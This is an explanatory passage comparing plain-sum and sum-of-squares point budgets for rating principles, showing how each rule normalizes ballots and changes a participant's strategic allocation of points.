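The participants want the same things in both columns, but the winner changes. The organizers could have produced either result by collecting ratings without a budget and normalizing them afterwards. Suppose each participant had given 100 points to every principle they wanted. Dividing each rating by the sum of that person's ratings would give the first column. Dividing it by the square root of the sum of their squared ratings, then multiplying by 100, would give the second. A budget therefore has participants normalize their own ratings, using a formula someone else chose.

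The formula also affects how people want to distribute their points. Suppose a participant values three principles at 6, 3 and 2, and an extra point is equally likely to help any of them. If her points must add up to 100, she does best to give them all to the first principle, so her ballot doesn't show how much she values the other two. If the squares of her points must add up to 4,900, she does best with 60, 30 and 20, which are exactly proportional to her values. Multiplying each principle's points by its value and adding the results gives 490 for this split, compared with 420 if she gives the first principle the maximum of 70 points.

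Limiting the sum of squared points, rather than the plain sum, gives participants a reason to show how strongly they feel about each principle relative to the others. But this works only if they think a point is equally useful on every principle. If a participant thinks her favorite is sure to win without her help, she does better to put her points on the others, and her ballot will then make it look as if she places no value on her favorite.
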